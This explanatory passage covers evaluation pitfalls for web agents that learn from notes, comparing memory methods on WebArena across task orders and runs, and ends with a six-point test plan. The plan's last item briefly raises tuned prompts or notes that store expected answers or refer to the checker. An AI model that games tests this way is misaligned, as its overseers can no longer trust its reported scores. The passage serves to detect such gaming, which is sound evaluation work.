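Some agents have no separate tuning phase. Instead, they write notes after each task and consult them on later ones. Each task is new when the agent attempts it, so the pass rate over the whole sequence already measures performance on unseen tasks. But the notes depend on which tasks came first and on how those attempts happened to go.

Ye and colleagues tested two such methods with GPT-5-mini. Agent Workflow Memory records the steps of successful attempts, and ReasoningBank also records lessons from failures. The researchers ran each method three times in the benchmark's usual task order and three times in each of two random orders. VisualWebArena is a related benchmark that also requires the agent to interpret images. The table shows average pass rates in per cent:

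| Benchmark and method | Usual order | Random order 1 | Random order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, no memory | 54.8 | – | – |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, no memory | 54.9 | – | – |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

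On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the usual task order and lost about 4.5 in random orders. The usual order tends to start with easy tasks, so the first notes come mostly from successful attempts, but real users don't sort their requests by difficulty. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank did slightly better in random order. When tested with other models in one random order on WebArena, it scored 3.6 points below the agent without memory for GPT-OSS-120B, but only about 1 point below for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

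Even the gain in the usual order is uncertain. After three more runs with and without memory, the estimated gain fell to 1.4 points, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

Memory also tended to make results less repeatable. The researchers measured the spread between runs for both memory methods in 12 groups of tasks, and it was larger than without memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons. On tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give a poor estimate of spread, but with six runs the spread was still larger with memory in five of WebArena's six groups.

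This can happen when a bad lesson spreads. When WebArena's map site failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated travel distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe and ignores roads. Occasionally the answer was accepted, and the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent used the method later. Other saved lessons involved using programming interfaces that the agent could not use, or waiting for a user's confirmation that would never come.

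The researchers tried to prevent such lessons by giving the note-writing model the scoring criteria, error messages from the website and clearer instructions. This raised ReasoningBank's scores in the two random orders by 2.9 and 1.1 points, but both scores remained below the score without memory.

### A test plan for a tuned agent

These problems call for a few controls beyond an ordinary final test:

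1. **New tasks in their own column.** Choose them before the first round of tuning and never average them with old ones.
2. **Repeated runs.** Repeat the tuning as for any other search, and start an agent with memory from an empty memory each time.
3. **Shuffled order.** Use the same few random orders for every method, and report each order separately, since one bad order can disappear in an average.
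4. **Equal compute for the untuned agent.** If the tuned agent costs twice as much per task, let the untuned agent try twice. It must choose between its answers by a method that will be available in real use, such as a judge model, and not by the hidden tests.
5. **A second base model.** Freeze the tuned harness and compare it with that model's own untuned result. If the gain disappears, the claim covers only the first model.
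6. **A reading of the changed text.** Search prompts, notes and code for task names, file paths, expected outputs and references to the checker. Then delete the suspicious lines and run the agent again. If the score falls on old tasks but not on new ones, those lines were probably stored answers.

The additional runs are affordable with a small model. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini at about $25, so three runs in each of three orders, plus three runs without memory, would cost roughly $300. With a large model or tasks that take hours, researchers may have to test fewer methods to repeat each one often enough.
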